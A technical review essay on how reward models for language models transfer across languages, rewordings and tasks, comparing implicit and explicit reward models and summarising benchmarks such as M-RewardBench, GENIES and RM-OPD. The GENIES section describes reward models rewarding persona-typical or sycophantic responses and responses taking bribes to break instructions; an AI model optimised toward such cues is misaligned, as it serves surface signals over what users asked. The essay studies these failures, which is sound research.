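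The losses in Chinese chat are harder to explain. The three English models, including the larger one, score between 54.7 and 58.7%, not far above guessing. The twelve models trained on translations score between 61.2 and 73.5%. Nine of those twelve had no Chinese preference pairs either, so a lack of Chinese training data cannot fully explain the English models' weakness. Models trained on translations may learn to ignore the awkwardness of translated text, while the English models may penalise it in the wrong places. Hong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

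### Why merging the languages did not help

To explain the English models' lead, Hong and colleagues examined the networks' hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a network computes from a text on the way to its output. They took passages that exist in all five languages, recorded the last hidden state for each version and stacked the five states as the rows of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁ to σ₅ in descending order, measure how much the rows extend in successive perpendicular directions. The measure is the share of the largest:

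f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

If the five states are identical, only σ₁ differs from zero and f is 1. If they are orthogonal and equally long, the singular values are all equal and f is 0.2. For states of equal length in which every pair has the same cosine c, the value is

f = √(1 + 4c) / (√(1 + 4c) + 4√(1 − c))

This gives 0.38 when c is 0.5, 0.63 when c is 0.9 and 0.85 when c is 0.99.

The English reward models stayed closest to the value of the original language model. The Korean ones moved furthest towards 1, and the shifts were greater in Llama than in Qwen. Accuracy roughly followed the same pattern. The Korean Qwen model had the lowest average over the five test languages, the Korean Llama model was nearly tied for the lowest, and training in the target language reduced accuracy more in Llama than in Qwen. Hong and colleagues concluded that training on non-English data collapses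 distinctions present in the original network, and that a good reward model should preserve them.

This is puzzling at first, because we might expect the reward model that merges languages most to score answers most accurately. A model that scored answers only on their meaning would give a Korean answer and its Spanish translation the same score, and it could do so by giving them the same hidden state.

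But f compares only translations of the same passage. A network that gave every text the same state would also reach 1, and it could not judge anything. To distinguish this collapse from neutrality between languages, we would need the same measurement on passages with different meanings, because a language-neutral network would still give those passages different states.

A reward model also does not need to merge the hidden states to be neutral between languages. Its final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so two states can differ in many ways and still receive the same score if the differences cancel in that sum. The hidden state can therefore encode a text's language without the language affecting the score.

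Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, improved transfer by training a reward model to represent English and the target language similarly. They used English preference pairs and unlabelled text in the target language. They trained a second output of the network, called a critic, to distinguish the two languages, and trained the rest of the network to make this harder by bringing the languages' hidden states closer together. At the same time, they trained the reward output on the English pairs. These pairs were answers to Reddit questions about law, science and general knowledge, which Wu and Choudhury translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese for the test.

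Without the merging step, the English reward model averaged 62.1%. With it, accuracy rose to 66.1%, about the same as a reward model trained on translated preferences in the target language. The mathematical bound that motivates the method helps to explain the difference from Hong and colleagues' result. It reads:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × W

Here the errors are average probabilities of preferring the worse response, W is the distance between the two languages' distributions, and K limits how sharply the reward can change. Bringing the languages together reduces W, but this helps only if the source error also stays low. A network that gives every input the same representation has a W of zero but a source error of one half. Wu and Choudhury kept training on English preferences to prevent this, while nothing in Hong and colleagues' training controlled which distinctions the network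 lost.

English reward models are not always better. In the same experiment, before merging, the English model was about four points less accurate than the target-language model, even though the target-language model was trained on machine translations. Wu and Choudhury used the same translation system for the training and test data, which probably helped the target-language model. They also used a different, smaller base model, with two billion parameters.

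### Using the scores to train a policy

Hong and colleagues then tested whether the English reward models' accuracy carried over to a trained policy. They translated 10,000 prompts into each language, sampled four responses to each from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and had a reward model score them. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, then trained the same Qwen model on these preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reinforcement learning stage.

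GPT-4o judged the policies' answers to 805 prompts against answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Training with the English reward model's labels raised the win rate in all four languages, by up to 9.3 percentage points in Spanish. These policies did better than those trained with target-language labels in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and equally well in Chinese. The paper's introduction gives an average increase of 9.5%, which must be on another scale because it exceeds the largest gain.

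In Chinese, policies trained with English reward models tied with those trained with Chinese ones, even though the English reward models trailed by 11 to 14 points on the chat section of RewardBench, where the prompts are much like the general instructions used here. As with the summaries, accuracy on a fixed test was a weak predictor of training results.

All these win rates depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which Hong and colleagues acknowledge may be biased or less reliable in some languages. Unlike Wu and colleagues in the summary experiment, they had no human readers to check it. They also report win rates without correcting for length.

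### Labels from an English policy

A policy trained with DPO can itself serve as a reward model. Its implicit reward for a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

which is positive when training has made the response more probable. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, used this to label responses in other languages without a separate reward model. They started from a Llama 3 model that others had trained with DPO on English preferences. It wrote ten responses to each prompt in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. Yang and colleagues then scored the foreign-language responses as answers to the English version of the prompt, with an added instruction to reply in the language concerned. They subtracted a penalty for length, formed pairs from the best and worst responses and trained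 the policy on them, then repeated the procedure.

To check the labels, they asked GPT-4o to judge 100 pairs per language. The table shows how often each scoring method agreed with it.

| Scoring method | English | Average of the other four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, English prompt | 71% | 65% |
| Implicit reward, prompt in the response's language | 71% | 56% |
| Implicit reward, response translated into English | 71% | 47% |
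| Ordinary reward model trained on multilingual chats | 65% | 62% |

The first two rows differ only in the language of the prompt. Changing it lowers the score by nine points, so the implicit reward depends heavily on something other than the content of the answer. The third row is below 50%, and Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorted the responses. Implicit rewards may be especially sensitive to such distortion because they are computed from the probabilities of individual words. The gap between the first and last rows could easily be due to chance, since each average is based on only 400 non-English comparisons.

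After two rounds, the win rate had risen by 12.72 points on average. A statistical correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, an adjustment that Hong and colleagues did not report, cut the gain by more than half, to 5.97 points. The remaining gain suggests that English preferences contain something useful in other languages besides a bias toward length.

### Weaker transfer in other languages

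Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese all have plenty of text, but *M-RewardBench* covers a broader range of 23 languages, with about 2,900 preference pairs in each. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues used it to test classifiers that output a score, implicit reward models from DPO, and generative reward models, which are language models prompted to name the better response. Compared with the English RewardBench, scores fell by 3% on average for generative models and by more than 8% for each of the other two types. The largest drop was over 13%.

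Some models scored much higher in some languages than in others. Tülu 2.5 13B, a classifier, ranged from 56.3% in Hindi to 75.2% in Portuguese, while GPT-4 Turbo ranged only from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. Averaged over all the models, scores were highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%). The amount of text available in a language explains only part of the variation, since the benchmark classes Hindi as a high-resource language.

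Among the ten best models, the average drop was about six points for ordinary chat, hard chat and safety, but 2.3 points for reasoning. The smaller drop in reasoning is consistent with the English models' strength in that category. Judgments of objective answers may transfer best, or translation may alter equations and program code less than prose.

When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB, a weaker open translation model, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 percentage points, a drop comparable to the generative models' entire average loss. Some of the apparent failure of transfer is therefore due to translation errors in the test.

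They also asked native speakers to label a sample of the translated pairs. The speakers agreed with the original labels 80.0% of the time in Spanish, 84.1% in Hindi and 86.7% in Indonesian. After filtering and corrections, agreement rose to between 94.2% and 98.0%. Most disagreements concerned safety, where an annotator had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Gureja and colleagues treated these as errors and settled them in discussion with the annotators. The final figures are therefore better evidence that the labels follow the benchmark's rules than of what native speakers would choose unprompted.

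Zhou and colleagues describe the *M-RewardBench* translations as professional human work, which conflicts with the benchmark's own account. They found that the same content scores higher in languages with less text, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between a language's share of web text and its average reward. Uneven machine translation could have contributed to these differences, although it is not obvious why worse translations would get higher scores. Correcting the scores by a fixed amount per language removed an average of 60.9% of the gap in acceptance rates. The rest remained partly because the spread of scores also varied between languages.

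*Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests judges of images and text, notes that none of the 23 languages in *M-RewardBench* counts as low-resource, and adds Bengali and Kazakh for this reason. Indian languages with little data have too few preference pairs for ordinary training, so *Relic* proposes placing examples of judged responses in the reward model's input.

*CroCo* (2026) reports that a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, outperforms the models in the original *M-RewardBench* study. The size of the gap between English and other languages in that study is therefore out of date, though *mR3* (2025) still describes reward models as weaker outside English.

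Translated tests also cannot show whether a reward model matches the preferences of people in another country, since the judgements come from English. *M-RewardBench* explicitly leaves out cultural preferences, although it reports individual pairs on which a native speaker preferred the opposite response. Zhang and colleagues built a separate benchmark for ten cultures, covering everyday knowledge, values, safety and language use, and found that its scores correlated positively with the results of cultural alignment. *CRISP* (2026) trains a reward model for situations in which the relevant norm is never stated, on the premise that a strong general reward model may not transfer to such judgements. In these tasks, what counts as a good response changes with the language, so a reward model could reproduce its English judgements exactly in another language and still be wrong.

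### Do policies carry over as well?

Policies might transfer across languages less well than reward models, because a policy has to write in the new language and a reward model only has to read it. In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied policy transfer on mathematics problems, comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one language at a time and tested it on grade-school problems in ten languages. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, so the study did not use a learned reward model.

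| Training | English | Chinese | German | Bengali | Swahili | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 48.3 | 33.5 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 31.8 |
| Imitation, English | 64.7 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 26.2 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Reinforcement, English | 85.8 | 72.1 | 70.8 | 47.5 | 9.5 | 62.7 |
| Imitation, German | 63.9 | 54.2 | 57.5 | 28.8 | 8.4 | 46.3 |
| Reinforcement, German | 91.0 | 77.6 | 80.5 | 63.3 | 15.9 | 71.5 |

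Reinforcement learning in English raised accuracy by 22 points in English and by an average of 32 points in the other nine languages. Some of this improvement may be due to the low starting point, since a model that solves 1.2% of problems in Bengali may be failing to give its answer in the expected form. Swahili improved by only two points. German training worked better than English training, even for English problems, but only with reinforcement learning.

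On a harder set of problems, the policies trained by reinforcement learning on Chinese or German never reasoned in German when the question was in German. In one example, the German-trained policy solved a German problem by reasoning mostly in English. When Huang and colleagues added a reward for staying in the language of the question, the German-trained policy's average accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.0%. Much of what transferred was therefore the ability to solve problems in whatever language worked best. This is useful if only the final answer matters, but less useful to a German pupil who wants to follow the explanation.

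Policies, like reward models, transfer less well to languages with little text. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a larger study with nine base models, found that English was often not the best training language. For two of the Qwen models, training in Bengali transferred best to Chinese. In Swahili and Telugu, data in the target language helped more and transfer from other languages was weaker. Rewarding the models for reasoning in English generally gave better results than rewarding them for reasoning in the language of the prompt, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding.

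These results do not show whether policies or reward models transfer better. Huang and colleagues measured correct answers in mathematics, while Hong and colleagues measured the ordering of preference pairs, and they used different training data. A fair comparison would require training a reward model and a policy separately on the same preferences in one language, then testing both in another. No such study seems to have been published. Yang and colleagues came closest, with an English-trained model that served as both policy and reward model. But they had no separate reward model trained on the same data, and their ordinary reward model was trained on different, multilingual chats.

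## Two kinds of reward model trained on the same data

Yang and colleagues labelled responses with an implicit reward model, which computes its scores from a policy's word probabilities. An explicit reward model has a separate scoring layer. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same preference pairs and with the same loss. The two kinds transferred quite differently, although they differed only in how they calculated the score.

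An earlier comparison had already found that explicit reward models generalize better than implicit ones. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained models with two and seven billion parameters on one preference dataset at a time. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons, which is practically a tie. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit models were 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. A more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), also found that explicit models judge responses better than DPO policies built on the same base model. Razin and colleagues investigated the cause of this difference.

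### Two ways to read a score from one network

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each position in a response, the network computes a hidden state h from all the preceding tokens. It then multiplies h by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities for the next token.

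An explicit reward model replaces this matrix with a single list of weights, u, and applies it to the hidden state of the complete prompt and response:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

An implicit reward model keeps the matrix and uses the DPO reward from the previous section:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

An implicit model's score is based on the logarithm of the response's probability. That probability is the product of the token probabilities, so the score is a sum with one term per token. Two differently worded responses get the same score only if their terms add up to the same total, whereas an explicit model can score them the same because their final hidden states are alike.

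### Why an implicit score depends on the exact tokens

To keep the analysis manageable, Razin and colleagues assumed that training leaves the hidden states fixed and changes only u in the explicit model and the unembedding matrix in the implicit one. They then asked how one training step on a single preference pair changes the score of some other response y′ to a prompt x′.

In the explicit model, the step adds a multiple of h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected) to u. The other response's score therefore changes by

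η g × h(x′, y′) · [h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected)]

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order. The tokens of y′ matter only through its hidden state. If the base model represents "certainly" much as it represents "yes", training on one raises the score of the other.

In the implicit model, the step raises the probability of the chosen response one token at a time. The probabilities at each position must sum to one, so raising "yes" lowers its alternatives, and "certainly" is one of them. The exact change is a sum over all pairings of a token in the new response with a token in a training response. Let a be the new token and A the text before it, and let b be the training token and B the text before it. For the chosen response, each pairing contributes the inner product of the hidden states for A and B, multiplied by

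ρ = s − π(a|B) − π(b|A) + Σ π(v|A) π(v|B)

where s is 1 if a and b are the same token and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Pairings with the rejected response contribute with the opposite sign.

Suppose that both contexts give "yes" a probability of 0.6, "certainly" 0.3 and some third word 0.1. The sum at the end is then 0.46. When the model trains on "yes" as the chosen answer, ρ is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.46 = 0.26 for a new response that uses "yes", but 0 − 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.46 = −0.44 for one that uses "certainly". If the hidden states point in similar directions, the training step raises the score of the first response and lowers that of the second, although the two words mean the same thing. Similar contexts make this worse, because synonyms are then alternatives for the same position.

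Razin and colleagues proved a more extreme result for single-token responses. Training the implicit model changes only the matrix rows for tokens that appear in the training responses. The score difference between two tokens that never appeared there stays at zero, so the model's accuracy on such pairs is 50% however long it trains and however good its hidden states are. The explicit model's weights converge to the direction that separates the chosen from the rejected hidden states by the widest margin, so it eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this direction ranks correctly.

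### A test with reworded agreement

The experiments trained all of the network's parameters, so the results do not depend on assuming that hidden states are fixed. The simplest experiment used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. The chosen responses agreed, for example "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, for example "My judgement: no". Razin and colleagues trained four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 80 prompts and tested them on 40 others. They tested with both the original responses and reworded ones such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

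Both kinds of reward model ordered all the original pairs correctly. On the reworded pairs, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

An accuracy of 2% means that the implicit models separated agreement from disagreement almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. The competition between synonyms can explain this, since training takes probability from other ways of agreeing and gives some to other ways of disagreeing. The wording of the test may also have contributed, because two of the four rejected originals and both reworded agreements begin with "My", whereas both reworded disagreements begin with "I". An implicit model that had learned to avoid starting with "My" would get these pairs wrong for that reason alone. It would still be relying on tokens, but this possibility makes the 2% a poor guide to how badly implicit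 models handle rewording in general.

### Chat, mathematics and code

The larger experiment used six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with one to eight billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained each on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat responses that GPT-4 had compared, and separately on 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from RewardMATH. Both kinds of reward model had an average accuracy above 99% on the training pairs.

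For the tests of changed wording, GPT-4.1 either paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses, using as few of the original words as possible, or translated them into French or Spanish. The prompts stayed in English. Razin and colleagues read 40 of the paraphrases and found that 39 preserved the meaning. The remaining tests used the mathematics and code pairs from RewardBench. Each test set had 200 pairs, and the table gives the accuracy averaged over the six models and three training runs of each.

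| Test set | Explicit, chat training | Implicit, chat training | Explicit, maths training | Implicit, maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
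| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After chat training, the explicit models led on ordinary chat and on all three reworded versions (paraphrased, Spanish and French). They won all 18 individual comparisons on the paraphrases, 16 in Spanish and 13 in French. The implicit models won two of the French comparisons. Razin and colleagues counted differences of up to one point as ties. The French lead of 2.9 points is about six of the 200 test pairs.

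Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust to changes of wording. The implicit models were less accurate after such changes, but it is less clear that they lost more accuracy. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds by between six and seven points. Because the implicit models started closer to chance, they kept only about half of their margin over guessing, while the explicit ones kept three quarters, as the token account predicts. But translation into French lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 10.7 points and the implicit models' by only 3.0, and the pattern in Spanish was similar. The token account seems to predict the opposite, since a French translation shares even fewer tokens with the English training data than an English paraphrase does. Perhaps the implicit models relied partly on features that translation preserves better than paraphrasing does,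 such as length, layout or names, but the study did not test for this.

They also attribute the gap on ordinary chat to tokens, because the test responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. This is plausible, but Lin and colleagues found almost no gap on held-out pairs from the training dataset, so the gap presumably depends on the training set-up too.

The two kinds of model differed most after training on mathematics. Both scored 97% on new pairs from RewardMATH, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models scored close to chance. Razin and colleagues treat the move to RewardBench as a change of wording within the same domain. The formatting cue in the RewardBench pairs makes the explicit models' score there weaker evidence that they recognise correct mathematics.

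The ranking of the two kinds of model often reverses when the domain changes. After chat training, the implicit models led by 22.4 points on RewardBench mathematics and by 7.6 on code, and tied on RewardMATH. After mathematics training, they led on code again, by 13.6 points. On chat, both kinds of mathematics-trained model scored below 50%, so it matters little which was ahead.

Razin and colleagues don't explain why the implicit models do better on code. One possible reason is that a faulty program often differs from a correct one in only a few tokens. Two such programs may have nearly the same final hidden state, while a score computed token by token reflects the difference directly.

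Explicit models sometimes do better when the subject changes, as they did when Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The two results are compatible if explicit models retain more of what they learned when moving from one kind of prose to another than when moving from chat to code.

### Is generating good answers the obstacle?

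An older explanation of the gap is based on the fact that the implicit model both scores and writes answers, so raising the score of a correct answer also raises the probability that the model writes it. According to this explanation, if writing a correct answer is harder than recognising one, an implicit model has the harder task and should judge less accurately.

Razin and colleagues objected that the score measures a change in probability, and that a tiny probability can grow a lot and still be tiny. They proved that an implicit model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With their usual β of 0.01 and a margin of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A correct answer that the model first wrote once in a trillion attempts would still appear only about once in 45 million. For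 tasks where correct answers are fairly common at the start, the bound barely limits how much more common they can become.

Razin and colleagues also trained both kinds of reward model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists widely believe that finding one is hard in general. The models started from Pythia-1B, a small language model, and trained on 1,000 pairs of valid and invalid routes through ten points. On 200 new pairs, the implicit models were right 99.3% of the time and the explicit ones 98.0%. When the implicit models had to generate routes, they produced no valid ones for any graph in the training or test set.

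This is good evidence that a model can learn to judge without learning to generate. It does not show that the double role is harmless in chat, because the researchers did not run this test there. The result also fits the token account, since every route uses the same ten numbers and the test contains no unfamiliar tokens.

Two smaller differences between the two kinds of model could also have caused the gap. An implicit score uses the hidden states at every position in the response, and it subtracts the log-probability under the starting model. Razin and colleagues trained an explicit model on the average of all the response's hidden states, and an implicit one without the subtraction. The pattern of results stayed the same, but they tried this with only one base model.

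### Separating what a network represents from how it is scored

When the base model and data were the same, transfer depended on how the score was read from the network. A reward model can therefore fail to transfer even though the network it was built from represents the relevant difference. The agreement experiment shows this most clearly. Before any reward training, Razin and colleagues used the hidden states of the original responses to compute the direction that best separated agreement from disagreement. In the instruction-tuned models, that direction ordered every reworded pair correctly, but implicit reward models built from the same networks got nearly all of those pairs wrong.

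The same caution applies to explicit models. After training on chat data, they scored close to chance on RewardBench mathematics, while implicit models with the same starting point and data scored 73.7%. The networks or the chat data therefore contained something useful for these pairs that the explicit models did not use.

A third type of reward model receives the prompt, the response and a question such as whether the answer is correct, and its score is the probability of the token "Yes". Like an implicit model, it uses the unembedding matrix, but only to score that one token. After chat training, it averaged 66.6% on the three reworded test sets, compared with 66.5% for explicit models and 60.2% for implicit ones. Implicit models therefore seem to do worse under rewording because they score the response's own tokens. This comparison is slightly less controlled, because the third type was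 trained with a different loss.

The design does not establish that explicit models measure quality, because a hidden state also encodes tone, length and format, and a paraphrase can preserve all three. An explicit model that had learned to prefer a confident tone would pass the paraphrase test. The two trained reward models also no longer contain the same network, because training changed their hidden states in different ways.

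Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, offer another explanation. They also used the same base model and data for both kinds, and found explicit models better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 responses. They argue that an implicit model is more flexible because its output layer has a row of weights for every token, while an explicit model has a single row, so the implicit model more easily fits chance patterns in the training data. When they flipped preference labels at random, the implicit models memorised the labels and the explicit ones stayed at chance. The two explanations may describe the same weakness, since tokens are easy to memorise. But if flexibility is the main cause, the gap should shrink as the training set grows. Razin and colleagues used at most 2,000 pairs and did not vary the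 number.

Comparing both kinds of reward model on the same data can't show how much the data matter. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports an experiment that varies the data and keeps the model design fixed. An explicit scoring layer was trained on the frozen hidden states of a Llama model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. Accuracy on UltraFeedback depended on which dataset supplied the pairs, and large score gaps in training did not make up for poor coverage of the kinds of comparison in the test.

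Razin and colleagues measured accuracy and did not train policies with the scores. Lin and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter policy in a small experiment, using each kind of reward model to label the policy's new responses over two rounds of DPO. The policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

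## From Reddit summaries to news articles, and from chat to mathematics

After training on chat, the explicit reward models in Razin and colleagues' experiment scored close to chance on RewardBench mathematics. OpenAI had reported much more successful transfer between tasks in 2020. Its researchers collected human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them and used reinforcement learning to improve a policy with 6.7 billion parameters. They then tested the policy on summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, all the human judgements and reinforcement learning used Reddit posts, although the models' pretraining data included news articles.

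Labellers rated the news summaries from 1 to 7. The policy's summaries scored nearly as well overall as the human-written references, and better after a correction for length. A length correction cut Yang and colleagues' apparent gain by more than half, but here it raised the policy's relative score, presumably because its summaries were shorter than the references and labellers tended to prefer longer ones. OpenAI concluded that its models had learned "something more general about how to summarize text".

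This result is mostly about the policy, because the reward model scored only summaries of Reddit posts during reinforcement learning, and the policy then applied what it had learned to news articles. The researchers also reported that the reward model itself generalised to new datasets. But the two tasks are nearly the same, since both require a short text that covers the main points, and a cue such as fluent style probably goes with high ratings in both.

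### Sixty-nine changes of task with one standard

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) designed 69 changes of task to test what reward models carry over. They were concerned about work that people cannot check. A developer might train a reward model on requests for a healthy grocery list, where people can judge the answers, and hope that it also works on proposals for advancing AI safety research. Nobody can measure directly whether it does, so they proposed measuring transfer on loosely similar changes, such as from simple mathematics questions to university-level ones, much as engineers test aircraft parts in a wind tunnel.

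The reward models were versions of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. In every task, they predicted which of two responses followed an instruction better. Clymer and colleagues chose instruction-following as the standard because it is simple and because a developer could in principle use instructions to specify any other behaviour. Using the same standard throughout also makes failures easier to interpret, since a reward model that has learned it in one task does not have to learn a new one for the next.

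The changes fall into eight categories. Six are meant only to be extreme. One of these moves between skills, such as from programming to recalling facts about US history. Another trains the reward model to tell poor responses from even poorer ones and tests it on pairs where both are good, which imitates the problem of judging answers that are better than a person could write. The other two categories test for particular mistakes, using cases where following the instruction no longer coincides with the behaviour that normally accompanies it.

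ChatGPT wrote 24 of the 68 datasets, with GPT-4 filtering the results, and 11 came entirely from existing collections. The other 33 combine existing and generated text, and in most of them ChatGPT wrote only the worse responses. For the extreme changes, Clymer and colleagues asked ChatGPT for responses that fail to follow the instruction but are hard to recognise as poor. An undergraduate who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with the labels 93.8% of the time on average. Agreement was only 61% on a dataset about which of two Reddit comments received more upvotes, where the label reflects popularity more than how well a comment follows an instruction.

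### Good transfer for the wrong reason

Reward models generalised well across most of the extreme changes between training and test data. A LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, trained only on Python programming instructions, picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Training on easy Raven matrices, puzzles that ask for the missing piece of a pattern, gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones. Python exercises contain no history, so the model must have learned history before the preference training, which only had to make it use that knowledge. One possible explanation is that the reward model had learned to recognise when a response follows an instruction.

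Results on the probing datasets contradict this. One simplified example asks for the name of an animal that barks and offers $100 for an answer in capital letters, but forbids capitals. Using capitals breaks the instruction, but a person who wanted the money might do it. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often failed when the prompt offered money or a free personal trainer for a wrong answer. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models favour responses typical of personas, the kinds of character who write text on the internet, over responses that follow the instruction.

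They traced part of this to perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a response of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log π(token | everything before it))

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and it is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half. The reward models typically gave a higher score to the response with the lower perplexity. This can pick out the good answer in both Python and history, because the good answer in each may also look more like ordinary text. It fails when the instruction asks for something that people would not normally write.

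Unlike length and formatting, which are visible on the page, perplexity depends on what the network learned before it saw any preference pairs. A language model can compute it for text on any subject, so it is an unusually portable cue. Clymer and colleagues say that it only partly explains the good results. The way they built the datasets suggests that ChatGPT's style is another possible cue. Where ChatGPT wrote only the worse responses, a network could do well by recognising its style, which would presumably be similar in programming and history.

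Clymer and colleagues then collected the 15 hardest changes into a benchmark and tested different ways of training a reward model. The baseline was LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. Mass Mean Shift, which uses the network's internal representations, and several related methods generalised better than LoRA, but they were still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 changes. Because the benchmark contains only the hardest changes, this failure rate does not apply to changes of task in general.

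### Measuring what the base model could have done

A low score on a new task may only mean that the base model could not have done better. To allow for this, Clymer and colleagues also trained the same base model on the new task and used the result as an estimate of its capability. If S is the accuracy after training on the original task and T the accuracy after training on the new one, they define

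elicitation = S / T

They also subtract what the model would have achieved without any preference training. For this they use Z, the accuracy of always choosing the response with the lowest perplexity:

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

Suppose a reward model scores 60% on a new task. If training on that task brings the same base model only to 62%, elicitation is 60/62, or 0.97, and there was little more to transfer. If it brings the model to 95%, elicitation is 0.63. The formula counts correct guesses as capability, so a model that guesses at random would still score 0.81 in the first case. Subtracting the 50% expected from guessing from both scores changes elicitation to 0.83 and 0.22, which separates the two cases more clearly.

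T is only useful if training on the new task does not introduce a new cue. In the datasets on sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes), certain prompts correlate perfectly with the right answer. A model trained on them could learn to recognize the prompts and score highly without being able to resist sycophancy. Clymer and colleagues therefore measured T on a version without these prompts. They also used at most 650 training examples, so that training would mostly draw out abilities the model already had. They found evidence that even this little training can teach a new skill when the task is a simple algorithm. T is then too high, which makes transfer look worse than it was.

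### Step-by-step rewards outside mathematics

Reward models for reasoning have the same problem. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and most early ones scored mathematical solutions. Wang, Wu and colleagues' English process reward model worked well across languages, but their experiment covered only mathematics. *VersaPRM* addressed the limits of mathematical process reward models in other subjects.

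*VersaPRM* (2025) uses an inexpensive pipeline to generate step-by-step reasoning in several domains, then trains a process reward model on it. The paper reports that process reward models trained this way can improve reasoning in diverse domains at inference time, while the policy stays fixed. It leaves open whether the model would also work as the reward in reinforcement learning, and whether it would do better there than a purely mathematical one. It also calls for tests on harder and more open-ended problems.

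Training on more subjects is a sensible remedy, but its success does not show why training on mathematics was insufficient. The new data can teach the reward model to look for other kinds of error, and can also give it some of the facts it needs to find them. A step in a proof is wrong if it does not follow from the steps before it, but a step in a legal argument can be logical and still cite a rule that does not exist.

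### One reward model for mathematics, code and safety

*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared these effects more directly by adding one domain at a time. It used generative reward models that write a critique before naming the better response, with about 25,000 preference pairs for each of mathematics, code and safety. The safety pairs included harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless requests that only sound alarming, which it should answer.

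Researchers usually train such a reward model by pooling the pairs and applying reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct verdict. Su and colleagues compared this with their own method, also called RM-OPD. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over four test sets in each domain. The base model is a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length.

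| Training pairs | Method | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Prompted base model | 73.70 | 62.93 | 59.91 |
| One domain per model | Three specialists | 86.91 | 74.05 | 76.38 |
| Mathematics | Reinforcement learning | 83.87 | 68.57 | 56.25 |
| Mathematics | RM-OPD | 84.10 | 68.91 | 56.14 |
| Mathematics and code | Reinforcement learning | 84.71 | 70.50 | 55.73 |
| Mathematics and code | RM-OPD | 86.99 | 71.53 | 58.00 |
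| All three | Reinforcement learning | 81.76 | 71.75 | 75.15 |
| All three | RM-OPD | 86.02 | 73.85 | 78.60 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the reward model's accuracy on code by 5.6 points, about half of what the code specialist gained from training on code, but lowered its accuracy on safety by 3.7 points. Part of the gain on code may come from learning to write a usable critique and verdict, which every domain requires. But that would have helped with safety too, so something else must explain the difference. Checking a program resembles checking a derivation, whereas in safety the reward model should sometimes reject the more complete answer.

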